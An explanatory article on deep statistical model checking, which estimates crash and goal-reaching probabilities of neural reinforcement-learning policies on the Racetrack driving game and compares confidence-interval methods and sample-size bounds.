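# Statistical model checking of deep reinforcement learning policies

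## Learned policies, chance and the probabilities to be estimated

Statistical model checking estimates how likely a system is to behave as required. The analyst simulates the system many times, calculates the fraction of runs that meet the requirement, and bounds the error in that fraction. Classical model checking examines all the behaviour of a formal model to test it against a precisely written requirement, whereas statistical model checking samples that behaviour at random. Researchers have applied the statistical method to hardware, biology and computer security (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024, *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*).

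A newer use of statistical model checking is to evaluate policies from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. Even a small network has several thousand weights, and nobody can read off from them how often a network trained to drive will crash, but running the network in a simulator is much easier. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, call this combination deep statistical model checking (DSMC). They test it on Racetrack, a small driving game that is simple enough to explain completely and illustrates every term the method needs.

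### The rules of Racetrack

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game. Someone draws a track on squared paper, with walls, a start line and a goal line, and a car moves across the squares in steps. Four whole numbers describe the moving car: its position (x, y) and its velocity (dx, dy), meaning how many cells it covers per step in each direction. At every step the driver picks one of nine accelerations (ax, ay), where ax and ay can each be −1, 0 or 1. The acceleration changes the velocity, and the new velocity then moves the car:

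d′x = dx + ax and d′y = dy + ay

x′ = x + d′x and y′ = y + d′y

A car at (3, 5) with velocity (2, 0) that picks the acceleration (−1, 1) gets velocity (1, 1) and lands on (4, 6). A car with velocity (4, 0) needs four steps to stop and travels six more cells in that time, so a good driver has to brake well before a bend.

In the noisy version of the game, the chosen acceleration fails with a fixed probability, leaving the velocity unchanged. If this happened in the first example, the car would keep velocity (2, 0) and land on (5, 5). Gros and colleagues set the failure probability to 20% in most of their experiments. Baier, Christakis and colleagues, in *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions*, describe the noise as a model of a slippery road.

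A fast car jumps over cells, so the game also needs a rule for what it hits on the way. The model draws a straight line from the car's old position to its new one and rounds points on the line to the nearest cells, using as many points as the larger of its horizontal and vertical speeds. The game ends with a crash if the line leaves the grid or touches a wall cell, and with an arrival if it touches a goal cell. Earlier versions of Racetrack set the number of points by the horizontal speed alone. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues point out in *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model appearing in “Deep Statistical Model Checking”* that a car moving mostly vertically then got too few checks, with odd results.

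The game has no traffic, sensors or speed limit, and the driver always knows the exact position and speed. Baier and colleagues concede that it is very far from real automated driving. They value it as a testbed to which researchers can add the missing features one at a time.

### From the game to a Markov chain

Racetrack with noise is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a finite set of states S, a set of actions A, a start state s₀, and a function T that gives, for each state s and each action a available there, the probabilities of the possible next states. In Racetrack, a state consists of the car's position and velocity and whether it has crashed or arrived. For a given acceleration, T assigns probability 0.8 to the state that follows if the steering works and 0.2 to the state that follows if it fails. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current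 state and action, not on how the car got there.

An MDP assigns probabilities to the outcomes of each action but not to the choice of action, so the probability of a crash in Racetrack is defined only once a policy is fixed. A policy is a function π that assigns one available action π(s) to every state s, and a neural network with frozen weights can represent such a function. Under a fixed policy, the next state follows from the current one with the probabilities T(s, π(s)). The resulting process, which has states and transition probabilities but no decisions, is called the induced Markov chain. A run is one simulated execution of this chain from the start state until it ends or reaches a step limit, which Gros and colleagues set at 10,000 steps.

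To train a policy, the designer adds rewards to the model. Gros and colleagues gave 100 for reaching the goal line and a penalty of between 20 and 50 for hitting a wall. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each discounted according to how late it arrives:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With their discount factor γ = 0.99, a run that reaches the goal on step 20 has a return of about 82.6, and one that takes 40 steps has a return of about 67.6. The expected return is the average of G over all runs, weighted by their probability. Deep reinforcement learning searches for network weights that make this average large. It lets the network drive, compares the rewards it collects with the network's predictions, and adjusts the weights in small steps by gradient descent. In deep Q-learning, the variant that Gros and colleagues used, the network has nine outputs that estimate the return after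 each of the nine accelerations, and the policy takes the acceleration with the highest estimate.

### Two properties

The expected return combines speed, success and safety in proportions the designer chose to make training work. Someone who has to approve the driver will usually want quantities that are easier to interpret. Gros and colleagues check two such quantities, which they write in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens during a run.

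The first is the crash probability, P(◇ crashed). The symbol ◇ means "eventually", so a run satisfies the property if the car crashes at any point.

The second is the goal-reaching probability, P(¬crashed U goal), where ¬ reads "not" and U reads "until". A run satisfies ¬crashed U goal if the car reaches the goal at some step and has not crashed at any earlier step.

In Racetrack a run can crash, reach the goal, or do neither, because a car may stand still or drive in circles. The probabilities of crashing and of reaching the goal therefore add up to at most 1, and a low crash probability does not by itself show that the policy reaches the goal. Gross (2026) adds a threshold to the same two forms in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. For example, P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) requires a robot to reach its goal without a collision with probability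 at least 0.99.

### Computing the probability, or sampling it

Exhaustive checking computes the probability from the model. The program begins in the start state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that can follow, and repeats this for each new state until no more turn up. This gives the part of the induced Markov chain that a run can reach. The program then sets up one equation per state, where x(s) is the probability of reaching the goal without a crash from state s. The value of x is 1 at the goal, 0 after a crash, and elsewhere the average of x over the next states, weighted by their probabilities. States that cannot reach the goal are also set to 0 in advance, because the equation for a car that stands still forever would otherwise be x = x, which any number satisfies. A numerical solver then solves the equations, and the answer is exact up to a small numerical error.

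Statistical model checking generates k runs, gives each the value 1 if the property holds in it and 0 if not, and takes the mean. It never builds the chain, so it needs memory for little more than the current state. This matters because the number of states can grow beyond what a computer can store.

A corner small enough to do by hand shows both routes. A car stands still one cell west of a corner. Beyond the corner to the east is a wall, and the goal is the cell directly north of the corner. The policy first accelerates east and then, in the corner, turns north by picking (−1, 1). Steering fails with probability 0.2. The induced chain has four states:

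| State | Action | Steering works (0.8) | Steering fails (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: west of the corner, velocity (0, 0) | (1, 0) | Corner | Start |
| Corner: in the corner, velocity (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | Goal | Crash |
| Goal | none | – | – |
| Crash | none | – | – |

A failure at the start does no harm, because the car simply stays where it is. A failure in the corner sends it into the wall. The equations are

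x(Corner) = 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8

x(Start) = 0.8 · x(Corner) + 0.2 · x(Start)

and the second gives x(Start) = 0.8. Adding up the paths leads to the same number. The car can reach the goal with no failed start (0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64), with one (0.2 · 0.64), with two (0.04 · 0.64) and so on, and this infinite sum is 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8.

The decimals of π can serve as random numbers for sampling. The digits 0 and 1 stand for a steering failure, and 2 to 9 for success. The decimals begin 1, 4, 1, 5, 9. In the first run the car fails to start (1), then starts (4), then fails to turn and crashes (1). In the second it starts (5), turns (9) and arrives. The first 89 decimals give 40 runs, of which 36 reach the goal and 4 crash. The estimate is 36/40 = 0.9, while the computed value is 0.8. For 40 runs of this chain the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.06, so an error of 0.1 is not unusual.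 With 10,000 runs the standard deviation would be 0.004.

A model checker can also analyse the MDP exhaustively before anyone fixes a policy. In the example, a better driver would pick (1, 1) at the start and cut the corner diagonally. This move touches only the start and goal cells, and if the steering fails, the car is still at rest and can try again, so this driver reaches the goal with probability 1. The model checker can compute this maximum by taking the best action in each state instead of the policy's, and so show how much of the crash risk is due to the policy, which here is all 20%. Sampling the first policy does not reveal that a better one exists.

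### What a 95% interval means

An estimate of 0.9 is of little use without some indication of how far off it may be, usually a confidence interval. For 36 successes in 40 runs, the Clopper–Pearson method, which works directly from the probability of each possible count, gives a 95% interval from 0.763 to 0.972, which contains the true value of 0.8.

The 95% describes the method before it has produced any particular result. If many people each simulated 40 fresh runs and computed an interval in this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true value in the long run. Statisticians call this share the coverage. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues define their intervals this way in *PyDSMC*, which describes a software tool that brings statistical model checking to ordinary reinforcement learning environments. DSMC experiments often fix the interval's width beforehand. The Racetrack study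 required the probability of an error larger than ε = 0.01 to be below κ = 0.05, which gives a confidence of 1 − κ, or 95%. The number of runs needed is calculated separately.

The 95% describes how the method performs over many batches of runs, not the particular interval from 0.763 to 0.972. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call it the fundamental confidence fallacy to conclude that the true value lies in such an interval with probability 95%. The goal-reaching probability of a frozen policy is a fixed number, and a finished interval either contains it or does not. If an unlucky batch had produced only 24 successes in 40, the same method would have given an interval from about 0.43 to 0.75, which misses the true value of 0.8 even though the 95% procedure was correct. In practice the true value is unknown, so nobody can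 tell which intervals are wrong. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory, asked whether the 95% could be assigned to a computed interval and wrote that the answer was "obviously in the negative". Giving a computed interval a probability requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an assumption about how plausible each value was before the first run.

The misreading is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found it in every population investigated, including people with long experience. Neyman thought an interval was of practical use because someone who always acts as though it contains the true value will be wrong in at most 5% of cases.

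Gros and colleagues map a whole track by estimating the probability separately for a start in each cell. On a track with 400 cells, a procedure that only just meets its 95% guarantee would give about 20 estimates with an error above 0.01, and the map would not show which ones.

The guarantee also depends on how the runs are generated. *CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for certifying policies whose inner workings are unknown, states that the Clopper–Pearson interval requires independent runs with the same probability of success. Fresh random numbers for every run make the runs independent. The weights must also be frozen, because a network that keeps learning between runs is a slightly different policy each time, and its probability of success may change.

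## How a neural policy is simulated inside a formal model

To generate independent runs of a frozen policy, a program must combine a formal model, which specifies the available actions and their possible outcomes, with the trained network, which chooses among those actions. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) does this by treating the network as a "determinizer" of the MDP, which means that wherever the model allows several actions, the network's output determines which one is taken. The 2022 journal version by Gros and colleagues gives the full technical details.

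### One run, step by step

The simulator stores only the current state and repeats four operations:

1. It passes the current state to the network.
2. The network computes a score for each action and returns the action with the highest score.
3. The simulator looks up the probabilities that the model gives for this action in this state, and draws the next state with a random number.
4. It checks whether the new state settles the property. If the car has crashed or arrived, the run ends. If not, the loop starts again, up to the step limit.

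In Racetrack, the random number determines whether the steering works. Either way, the network receives the new state at the next step, with no separate signal if the steering failed.

The networks in the Racetrack study are small, with 15 whole-number inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units, and nine outputs, for a total of 5,769 weights and biases. The inputs are the position, the velocity, the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of the distance to the goal. The model's state doesn't include the wall and goal distances, but they can be computed from the position and the fixed map, so the network's action still depends only on the state.

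### Actions that the model does not allow

In an MDP, some actions may be unavailable in some states. For example, a warehouse robot can put down a parcel only while it is carrying one. A policy, by definition, picks from the set A(s) of actions available in state s. But a network has one output for every action in the model, so "put down" can score highest even when the robot is empty-handed. Gros and colleagues therefore call the network an action oracle, a function π from states to actions that may return an action outside A(s). They call a state stalled if the oracle returns an unavailable action there.

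To keep the process well defined, they extend the MDP before the simulation starts. They add a fresh action, written †, which is available everywhere, and a fresh state, written ‡. The action † leads to ‡ with probability 1, and in ‡ it is the only action, so a run that enters ‡ stays there forever. The policy σ for the extended MDP is

σ(s) = † if s = ‡ or π(s) is not in A(s)

σ(s) = π(s) otherwise

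The Markov chain that σ induces is the oracle-induced Markov chain, and this is the chain whose probabilities DSMC estimates.

An easier repair is to take the highest-scoring action among those that the model allows. The paper mentions this option but rejects it, because the aim is to measure the quality of the network, and choosing an impossible action is treated as a form of low quality. Suppose the robot's network chooses an impossible action in 5% of runs and reaches the goal in all the others, and suppose the repair would bring the 5% to the goal as well. The oracle-induced chain then has a goal-reaching probability of 0.95 and the repaired chain has 1, so the repair hides the defect completely. Training the defect away is not simple either. The paper notes that even for linear classifiers, the hard constraints that would guarantee an allowed action lead to non-convex optimisation problems,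 which are difficult to solve.

Their choice suits a network that acts alone. But if the real robot's software filters out impossible actions before they reach the motors, the filter is part of the policy, and the repaired chain accurately describes what will happen in the warehouse.

A stalled run, like that of a parked car, ends in neither a crash nor an arrival, so frequent stalling shows up only in the probability of reaching the goal. Gros and colleagues list the risk of stalling as another property that an analyst could estimate. Stalling cannot occur in Racetrack because the model allows all nine accelerations while the car is driving.

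### Why the network can stay a black box

The simulator needs the network's output only in the states that the runs visit, so it does not have to analyze how the network computes that output. Much other research on verifying neural networks does analyze the network's internals, for instance by computing bounds on the outputs for a whole range of inputs. Gros and colleagues point out that such methods mostly concern a single decision, one input and one output, whereas a driver makes a long series of decisions and each one changes the situation for the next. DSMC checks whole series of decisions, but only a sample of them. Since it uses only the network's outputs, a random forest or a hand-written program could take the network's place.

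The method still assumes that the black box's weights stay frozen and that its action depends only on the current state. A recurrent network breaks the second condition because it carries a memory from one step to the next, so it can return different actions on two visits to the same state. Sampling would still be possible in principle, since a policy that depends on the past also induces a Markov chain, whose states are whole histories, and a simulator could track the network's memory during the run. However, the oracle-induced chain is defined for networks without memory.

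Deep statistical model checking (DSMC) also assumes that the network's input is the model's own state. A policy that drives from camera images would need an additional function that renders each model state as an image, and adding one is left to future work. Klauck (2022), in *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning*, notes that some research on automated driving is independently moving towards the DSMC setting. In this research, one network reduces the image to a list of objects and their properties, and the decisions are based on that list. DSMC could then test the part that makes the decisions, but its estimate would not account for mistakes in the list unless they were added to the model as noise.

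A policy that sees only part of the state causes no such difficulty, because its action is still a function of the full state, which ignores the parts the policy can't observe. Klauck mentions the example of an automated car that can observe only its surroundings.

### The step limit

The crash and goal-reaching probabilities have no time limit, so a run satisfies "eventually crashed" however late the crash comes. But a simulation has to stop, and a run in which the car stays parked never ends. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, avoid this problem by considering only models in which every run ends with probability 1. Without this restriction, they explain, the simulator would need stronger checks for endless behaviour, which take more than a constant amount of memory. Racetrack does not meet the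 restriction because a car can stand still, so Gros and colleagues need their limit of 10,000 steps.

The limit changes what the runs measure. Let p be the true goal-reaching probability, p_L the probability of reaching the goal safely within L steps, and u_L the probability that a run is still undecided after L steps. Every run that reaches the goal late is among the undecided ones, so

p_L ≤ p ≤ p_L + u_L

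and the same holds for the crash probability. Suppose that out of 10,000 runs, 9,000 arrive, 600 crash and 400 hit the limit. If unfinished runs count as runs in which the property fails, the estimates are 0.90 for the goal and 0.06 for a crash. With unlimited time the same runs could have given anything up to 0.94 and 0.10. For the goal the limit errs on the cautious side, but for crashes it makes the policy look safer than it may be. This error comes on top of the sampling error ε, so an analyst should report the share of unfinished runs as well.

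For Racetrack, 10,000 steps is more than enough for most runs. Barto-big, one of the three tracks in the study, has 30 × 33 = 990 cells, so a car that visited every cell at one cell per step would need fewer than 1,000 steps. A car whose policy keeps it parked will never arrive, so stopping the run doesn't change the result. The limit matters for a policy that circles for a very long time and then escapes. If the chance of leaving the loop is 1 in 1,000 at each step, fewer than 1 run in 20,000 is still circling at the limit, but if the chance is 1 in 100,000, about 90% of runs are.

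### Policies that draw their actions

Deep Q-learning produces a policy that takes the top-scoring action. Other training methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually produce a network that gives each action a probability, and the agent draws from these. Both kinds induce a Markov chain. If p(a | s) is the probability of drawing the action a in the state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

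Σₐ p(a | s) · T(s, a)(s′)

where T(s, a)(s′) is the probability that the model gives to s′ after the action a. A top-action policy is the special case in which one action has probability 1.

The same network can perform differently in the two modes. In the corner example, the car must pick (−1, 1) to turn north, which succeeds with probability 0.8. Suppose the network assigns probability 0.9 to this action and 0.1 to (0, 0), which drives the car into the wall. If the simulator always takes the most probable action, the car reaches the goal from the corner with probability 0.8. If it samples the action from the network's distribution, the probability falls to 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72.

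Drawing actions at random from the network's output probabilities can also help. Suppose that at the start the network gives 0.99 to staying put and 0.01 to accelerating east, and that it always turns correctly in the corner. A car that always takes the most probable action never moves, so its probability of reaching the goal is 0. A car that draws its actions sets off after 125 steps on average and reaches the goal with probability 0.8. D'Argenio and colleagues state that for reaching a goal in the models they consider, at least one of the best policies is always deterministic. Randomness therefore cannot improve on the best deterministic policy, but it can improve a bad one. An estimate applies to the finished system only if that system selects actions the same way the simulator did.

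### How simulators settled choices before

Statistical model checkers had to resolve open choices long before they were connected to neural networks. Many choose uniformly at random among the available actions, and Gros and colleagues name PRISM and UPPAAL SMC as examples. On Racetrack, a random driver reaches the goal with probability below 0.1 from everywhere except directly at the goal line. This estimate is correct, but it describes a driver that nobody would use. An expert can also write a policy into the model by hand. Gros and colleagues did this for comparison, with a controller that brakes near walls and otherwise accelerates towards the goal.

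Lightweight strategy sampling can test thousands of policies and keep the best. D'Argenio and colleagues, who call policies "strategies", represent each one by a 32-bit number. When the simulator reaches a state with k available actions, it joins the policy's number to the state and passes the result to a hash function, which returns a scrambled but repeatable number h. The simulator then takes action number (h mod k) + 1. With nine actions and h = 4,711, the remainder is 4, so it takes the fifth action. If the run returns to the same state, the calculation gives the same action, so the simulator follows a consistent policy without storing a table of it.

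Sampling random policies needs no training, so it is useful when no policy exists yet. *An Overview of Modest Models and Tools* (2022) describes using the method to find routes through sparse constellations of nanosatellites. However, the sampled policies are arbitrary. If a track left only one workable acceleration in each of ten states, a randomly drawn policy would get all ten right about once in 3.5 billion attempts. The 32-bit numbers can identify about 4.3 billion policies, and D'Argenio and colleagues acknowledge that many interesting models have more. They also stress that sampling can show that a certain value is achievable but can never rule out a better policy.

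UPPAAL Stratego is closer to DSMC because it learns a policy by reinforcement learning and then evaluates it by simulation. It first computes which choices satisfy a set of hard constraints. Both this step and the learning store information for each state, which D'Argenio and colleagues expect may limit the size of the models the tool can handle. DSMC takes a policy already trained by any method and estimates how good it is.

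### Three tools

| Tool | Environment | Policy | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| modes with a network option | JANI model | File with the network's weights | Temporal logic formula |
| MoGym | JANI model, also used for training | PyTorch network, or any program that returns actions | Reach a goal while avoiding bad states |
| PyDSMC | Any Gymnasium environment | Any agent that returns actions | Function of the recorded run |

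The program modes is the statistical model checker of the Modest Toolset, a collection of tools for probabilistic models. It reads JANI, a format that several model checkers share. A JANI model consists of automata, which are state machines that exchange signals. In the Racetrack model, one automaton stores the car's position and velocity. It sends the start and end points of each move to a second automaton, which traces the line between them and returns "valid", "crash" or "goal". The files for different tracks differ only in the grid.

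Most people train networks in Python, but modes is a C# program. Gros and colleagues therefore exported the trained network's weights to a file and rebuilt the network inside modes, under a new option called Oracle. This works because only training needs the large Python libraries. To use a trained network, a program multiplies the inputs by weights, adds constants, replaces negative results with zero and passes the values to the next layer. The copy has to give the same outputs as the original, since otherwise the estimate describes a slightly different policy.

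MoGym, which Klauck developed with several of the same colleagues, extended this connection. Klauck describes two options that modes gained for resolving choices. NN loads a network's structure and weights from a file and evaluates the network with the library that also powers PyTorch, a standard tool for training networks. Oracle now connects modes to an arbitrary external program, which receives each state and returns an action.

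MoGym also turns the JANI model into a training environment. In reinforcement learning, the environment usually exists only as simulation code, and Klauck observes that this makes it hard to check an agent for consistency with stated properties. Using separate programs for training and checking can also distort the results. If a network learned to drive under the older collision rule, which checks too few points on steep moves, and modes then tested it under the corrected rule, some of the crashes would come from the mismatch. MoGym uses the same JANI file for both steps.

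A JANI model can contain choices that the agent does not control, such as the behaviour of another vehicle. MoGym makes these choices uniformly at random and warns the user. The resulting estimate applies when other vehicles behave randomly, and a hostile one could cause far more crashes.

Writing a formal model takes work, and most environments in reinforcement learning research do not have one. They follow Gymnasium, a Python interface with two main methods. The "reset" method starts a run, and "step" takes an action and returns an observation, a reward and flags that show whether the run has ended or been cut off. PyDSMC uses only this interface, so it works on Atari games and simulated robots as well as on grid worlds. It also chooses the statistical method for the confidence interval automatically. Gros and colleagues note that MoGym and the related tool COOL-MC bring formal models to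 reinforcement learning software but do not help with environments that lack a model.

Without a model, the user cannot write the property as a formula over states. Instead, the user writes a function that computes a number from the recorded run, so the property can refer only to what the environment exposes. In a grid task with moving obstacles, for example, Gros and colleagues recognise a collision by a reward of −1 in the last step. The † construction is not used either, because the environment's own code determines what an impossible action does. The step limit, where there is one, is usually part of the environment, so the user should check it before comparing results with those from modes.

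Gymnasium environments also often begin each run in a random position, as the obstacle task does, whereas modes starts from the model's initial state. With random starts, the PyDSMC estimate is an average over starting positions. If a policy always fails from one cell in a hundred and succeeds from all the others, its goal-reaching probability is 0.99, but that number does not show which cell is dangerous. With a formal model, the analyst can estimate each start cell separately, as in the Racetrack maps.

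## How many runs a confidence bound needs

Each run counts only as a 1 or a 0, whichever tool produces it. If s of n runs count as 1, the estimate of the unknown probability p is p̂ = s/n. The Racetrack study fixed ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05 beforehand, and these values determine the number of runs needed.

### A count that holds for every policy

The simplest formula comes from a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959 for coin tosses. Hoeffding later extended it to other bounded quantities, so the literature uses both names. The derivation starts with the chance that p̂ is too high by ε or more. For any positive number λ, p̂ − p ≥ ε means the same as exp(λn(p̂ − p)) ≥ exp(λnε). A positive random quantity with mean m reaches a level t with probability at most m/t, so

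P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε) · E[exp(λn(p̂ − p))]

Because the runs are independent, the mean on the right splits into n equal factors, one per run. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), whatever p is. The whole bound is then exp(−λnε + nλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers estimates that are too low, so the total chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Requiring this to be no larger than κ gives

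n ≥ ln(2/κ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, the analyst needs 18,445 runs, because ln 40 (about 3.689) divided by 0.0002 is 18,444.4.

The number of runs is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error ε requires four times as many. The table uses κ = 0.05 throughout, and its last column uses the normal approximation, which is introduced later.

| ε | Runs by Okamoto–Hoeffding | Runs by the normal approximation, p = 0.5 |
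|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 385 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 2,401 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 9,604 |
| 0.005 | 73,778 | 38,415 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 960,365 |

Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra runs than increasing precision, because the number of runs depends logarithmically on κ. With ε fixed at 0.01, lowering κ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number of runs only from 18,445 to 38,005.

The formula does not include the number of states, because the chain affects the result only through the single number p. The four-state corner example and a track with thousands of states therefore both need 18,445 runs, though each run may be longer in the larger model. D'Argenio and colleagues point out that sampling easily handles models with billions of states.

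### The normal approximation

The Okamoto–Hoeffding count is safe for every p, and it is wasteful for all of them. The estimate p̂ has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and for large n its distribution is close to a bell curve, which puts about 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Setting 1.96 standard deviations equal to ε gives

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / ε²

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where the formula gives 9,604 runs, a little over half of 18,445. With all 18,445 runs, the actual error probability for a policy with p = 0.5 is about 0.7%, compared with the permitted 5%. For a policy with p = 0.1, the same number of runs gives an error probability of a few in a million.

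The textbook confidence interval rests on the same approximation. It puts p̂ in place of the unknown p in the standard deviation and reports

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For the 40 runs drawn from the decimals of π, 36 of which succeeded, the normal interval extends from 0.807 to 0.993 and misses the true value of 0.8. Student's t method replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger number (2.02 for 40 runs) to allow for a standard deviation estimated from the same data. Its interval, from 0.803 to 0.997, also misses 0.8. Any method can miss on an unlucky batch, so what matters is the coverage, which is how often the interval contains the true value. For p = 0.8 and 40 runs, the coverage is the sum of the probabilities of all the success counts whose interval contains 0.8. It is 90.5% for the normal interval and 91.6% for Student's t, although both are nominally 95% intervals.

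The normal interval's coverage gets worse when the probability is near 0 or 1, and a good driver's crash probability is near 0. Suppose a policy crashes with probability 0.01 and the analyst makes 500 runs. A 95% normal interval then has a coverage of about 87%, and most of its errors make the policy look safer than it is. Its upper end is below 0.01 in 12% of batches, when this should happen in about 2.5%.

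Budde and colleagues call the normal interval and several of its refinements unsound because these methods guarantee 95% coverage only as an average over all values of p between 0 and 1. A frozen policy has one particular p, so good coverage at other values does not help the person who has to approve it. A sound method must have at least 1 − κ coverage at every p.

Budde and colleagues also measured the coverage of these intervals on 44 benchmark problems, with 1,000 runs per interval and 5,000 repetitions. The problems involve estimating average rewards, which has its own complications, so the figures do not carry over directly to crash probabilities. The lowest coverage was 0.908 for the normal interval and 0.902 for Student's t. Average coverage was close to the nominal 0.95, at 0.946 and 0.947 respectively, and the shortfall was statistically significant in about a fifth of the problems.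 The normal interval is therefore usually nearly right, which may explain why it is still used, but a user can't tell from the output when its coverage falls short.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson's method, from 1934, avoids the bell curve. Given s successes in n runs, it asks which values of p would make such a count too surprising:

- The lower end is the p at which s or more successes would have probability κ/2.
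- The upper end is the p at which s or fewer successes would have probability κ/2.

The interval for the 40 corner runs is 0.763 to 0.972 because 36 or more successes would occur in 2.5% of batches if p were 0.763, and 36 or fewer would occur in 2.5% of batches if p were 0.972. Software computes the ends as quantiles of the beta distribution, whose tail probabilities match those of the binomial. If B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile, the lower end is B(κ/2; s, n − s + 1) and the upper end is B(1 − κ/2; s + 1, n − s). The lower end is 0 when s = 0, and the upper end is 1 when s = n.

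The interval is sound for every true p and every n, however small. It lies wholly above p only if the count s is so high that, under p, a count of s or more has probability below κ/2. The counts that meet this condition form an upper tail of the distribution, so the chance of landing in that tail is also below κ/2. The same holds for intervals wholly below p. The interval therefore misses p with probability at most κ.

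Statisticians often call the method "exact". In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) consider this slightly misleading because the coverage usually exceeds 1 − κ. Counts are whole numbers, so the tail probabilities rarely add up to exactly 5%. For p = 0.8 and 40 runs, the coverage is 97.3%.

The interval's width depends on how many runs succeed, which is unknown before simulation. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the interval is widest when exactly half of the runs succeed, so a program can search in advance for the smallest n at which even that interval is no wider than 2ε. For ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, Budde and colleagues give 9,701 runs. This is 47% fewer than Okamoto–Hoeffding requires and only 97 more than the normal approximation, which does not guarantee the confidence level.

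With this count, the midpoint of the interval is within ε of p whenever the interval contains p. The estimate p̂ may not be, because the interval is not symmetric around it. The difference between the midpoint and p̂ is tiny here, but it can matter for small samples.

If p is far from 0.5, the 9,701 runs give more precision than the analyst asked for. For example, 97 crashes give an estimate of 0.01 and an interval from roughly 0.008 to 0.012, a half-width of about 0.002. The analyst may be tempted to stop sooner in such cases.

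### Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough

In 1965, Chow and Robbins studied a method that computes a normal interval after every run and stops as soon as the half-width is at most ε. They proved that its coverage approaches 1 − κ as ε shrinks towards 0, but this does not guarantee that coverage for any particular ε. In the benchmark test by Budde and colleagues, the method's coverage fell as low as 0.723.

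UPPAAL SMC uses the sound Clopper–Pearson interval in this method instead, but coverage can still be too low. Budde and colleagues computed the coverage of this variant for ε = 0.05 and κ = 0.1 and found it below 90% for some values of p.

The problem is the stopping rule, because the same data determine both when to stop and the estimate. Suppose p = 0.3, with ε and κ as in that calculation. A batch with an estimate of 0.25 needs only about 200 runs to make its interval narrow enough, while a batch with an estimate of 0.35 needs about 250. The batch with the low estimate therefore stops early and keeps its error, while the other gets about 50 more runs, which can reduce its error. Each interval would have been valid if the analyst had fixed n beforehand.

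A more general problem is checking the results several times and stopping at a favorable one. With ten separate batches, each with a 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses p is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Checks on one growing batch share runs, so the chance rises more slowly, but it still approaches 1 if someone checks after every run without limit. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far averages stray from the true mean.

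Fixing n in advance avoids all this, and it is what Budde and colleagues recommend. They also describe ways to look at the data and stay sound:

- **A pilot sample.** The analyst spends part of κ on a rough interval and uses the rest for a second sample, whose size depends on the worst p in the rough interval. Say 1,000 pilot runs contain 20 crashes, and a 99% Clopper–Pearson interval puts p below 0.035. With the remaining error chance of 0.04, about 1,500 fresh runs are then enough for ε = 0.01, which makes some 2,500 runs in all instead of 9,701.
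- **A stricter interval at every look.** Frey worked out how to choose a smaller κ for each look so that the overall coverage comes out right. The computation becomes very hard at sample sizes between 100 and 1,000, far too small for most model checking.
- **Chen's method.** This rule has shown no shortfall in tests, but nobody has proved it sound for p close to 0.5.

D'Argenio and colleagues faced a related problem because they wanted to be able to interrupt an open-ended search for policies at any time. They give the first batch of policies a fixed fraction f of the total error chance κ, the next batch the same fraction of what remains, and so on. With f = 0.5 and κ = 0.05, the shares are 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on, and they never add up to more than 0.05. The same scheme would work for repeated looks at a single policy, because the chance that any interval misses the true value is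 at most the sum of the separate chances. By the tenth look the share is about 0.00005, and the Okamoto–Hoeffding bound requires 2.9 times as many runs as it does for an error chance of 0.05.

### Is the probability below a threshold?

Often nobody needs the value of p. A regulator might only want to know whether a driver crashes in more than 1 or 2 runs out of 100, and Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which he published in 1945, answers such a question while looking after every run. It compares how well two candidate values explain the data. Take crash probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02. After n runs with c crashes, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

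Λ = (0.02/0.01)^c · (0.98/0.99)^(n − c)

Every crash doubles the likelihood ratio Λ, and every run without a crash multiplies it by about 0.99. The test stops in favour of a crash probability of 0.02 when Λ reaches an upper boundary, and in favour of 0.01 when it falls to a lower one. Wald's boundaries are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α is the permitted chance of choosing 0.02 when 0.01 is true and β is the permitted chance of the opposite mistake. With α and β both at 0.05, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19.

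If no crash occurs, Λ shrinks with each run, and the test accepts the lower risk once (0.98/0.99)ⁿ ≤ 1/19. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ 2.9444/0.010152 = 290.02, so the test stops after 291 runs. As a check, a policy with crash probability 0.01 completes 291 runs without a crash with probability 0.054, about 19 times the 0.0028 for a policy with crash probability 0.02.

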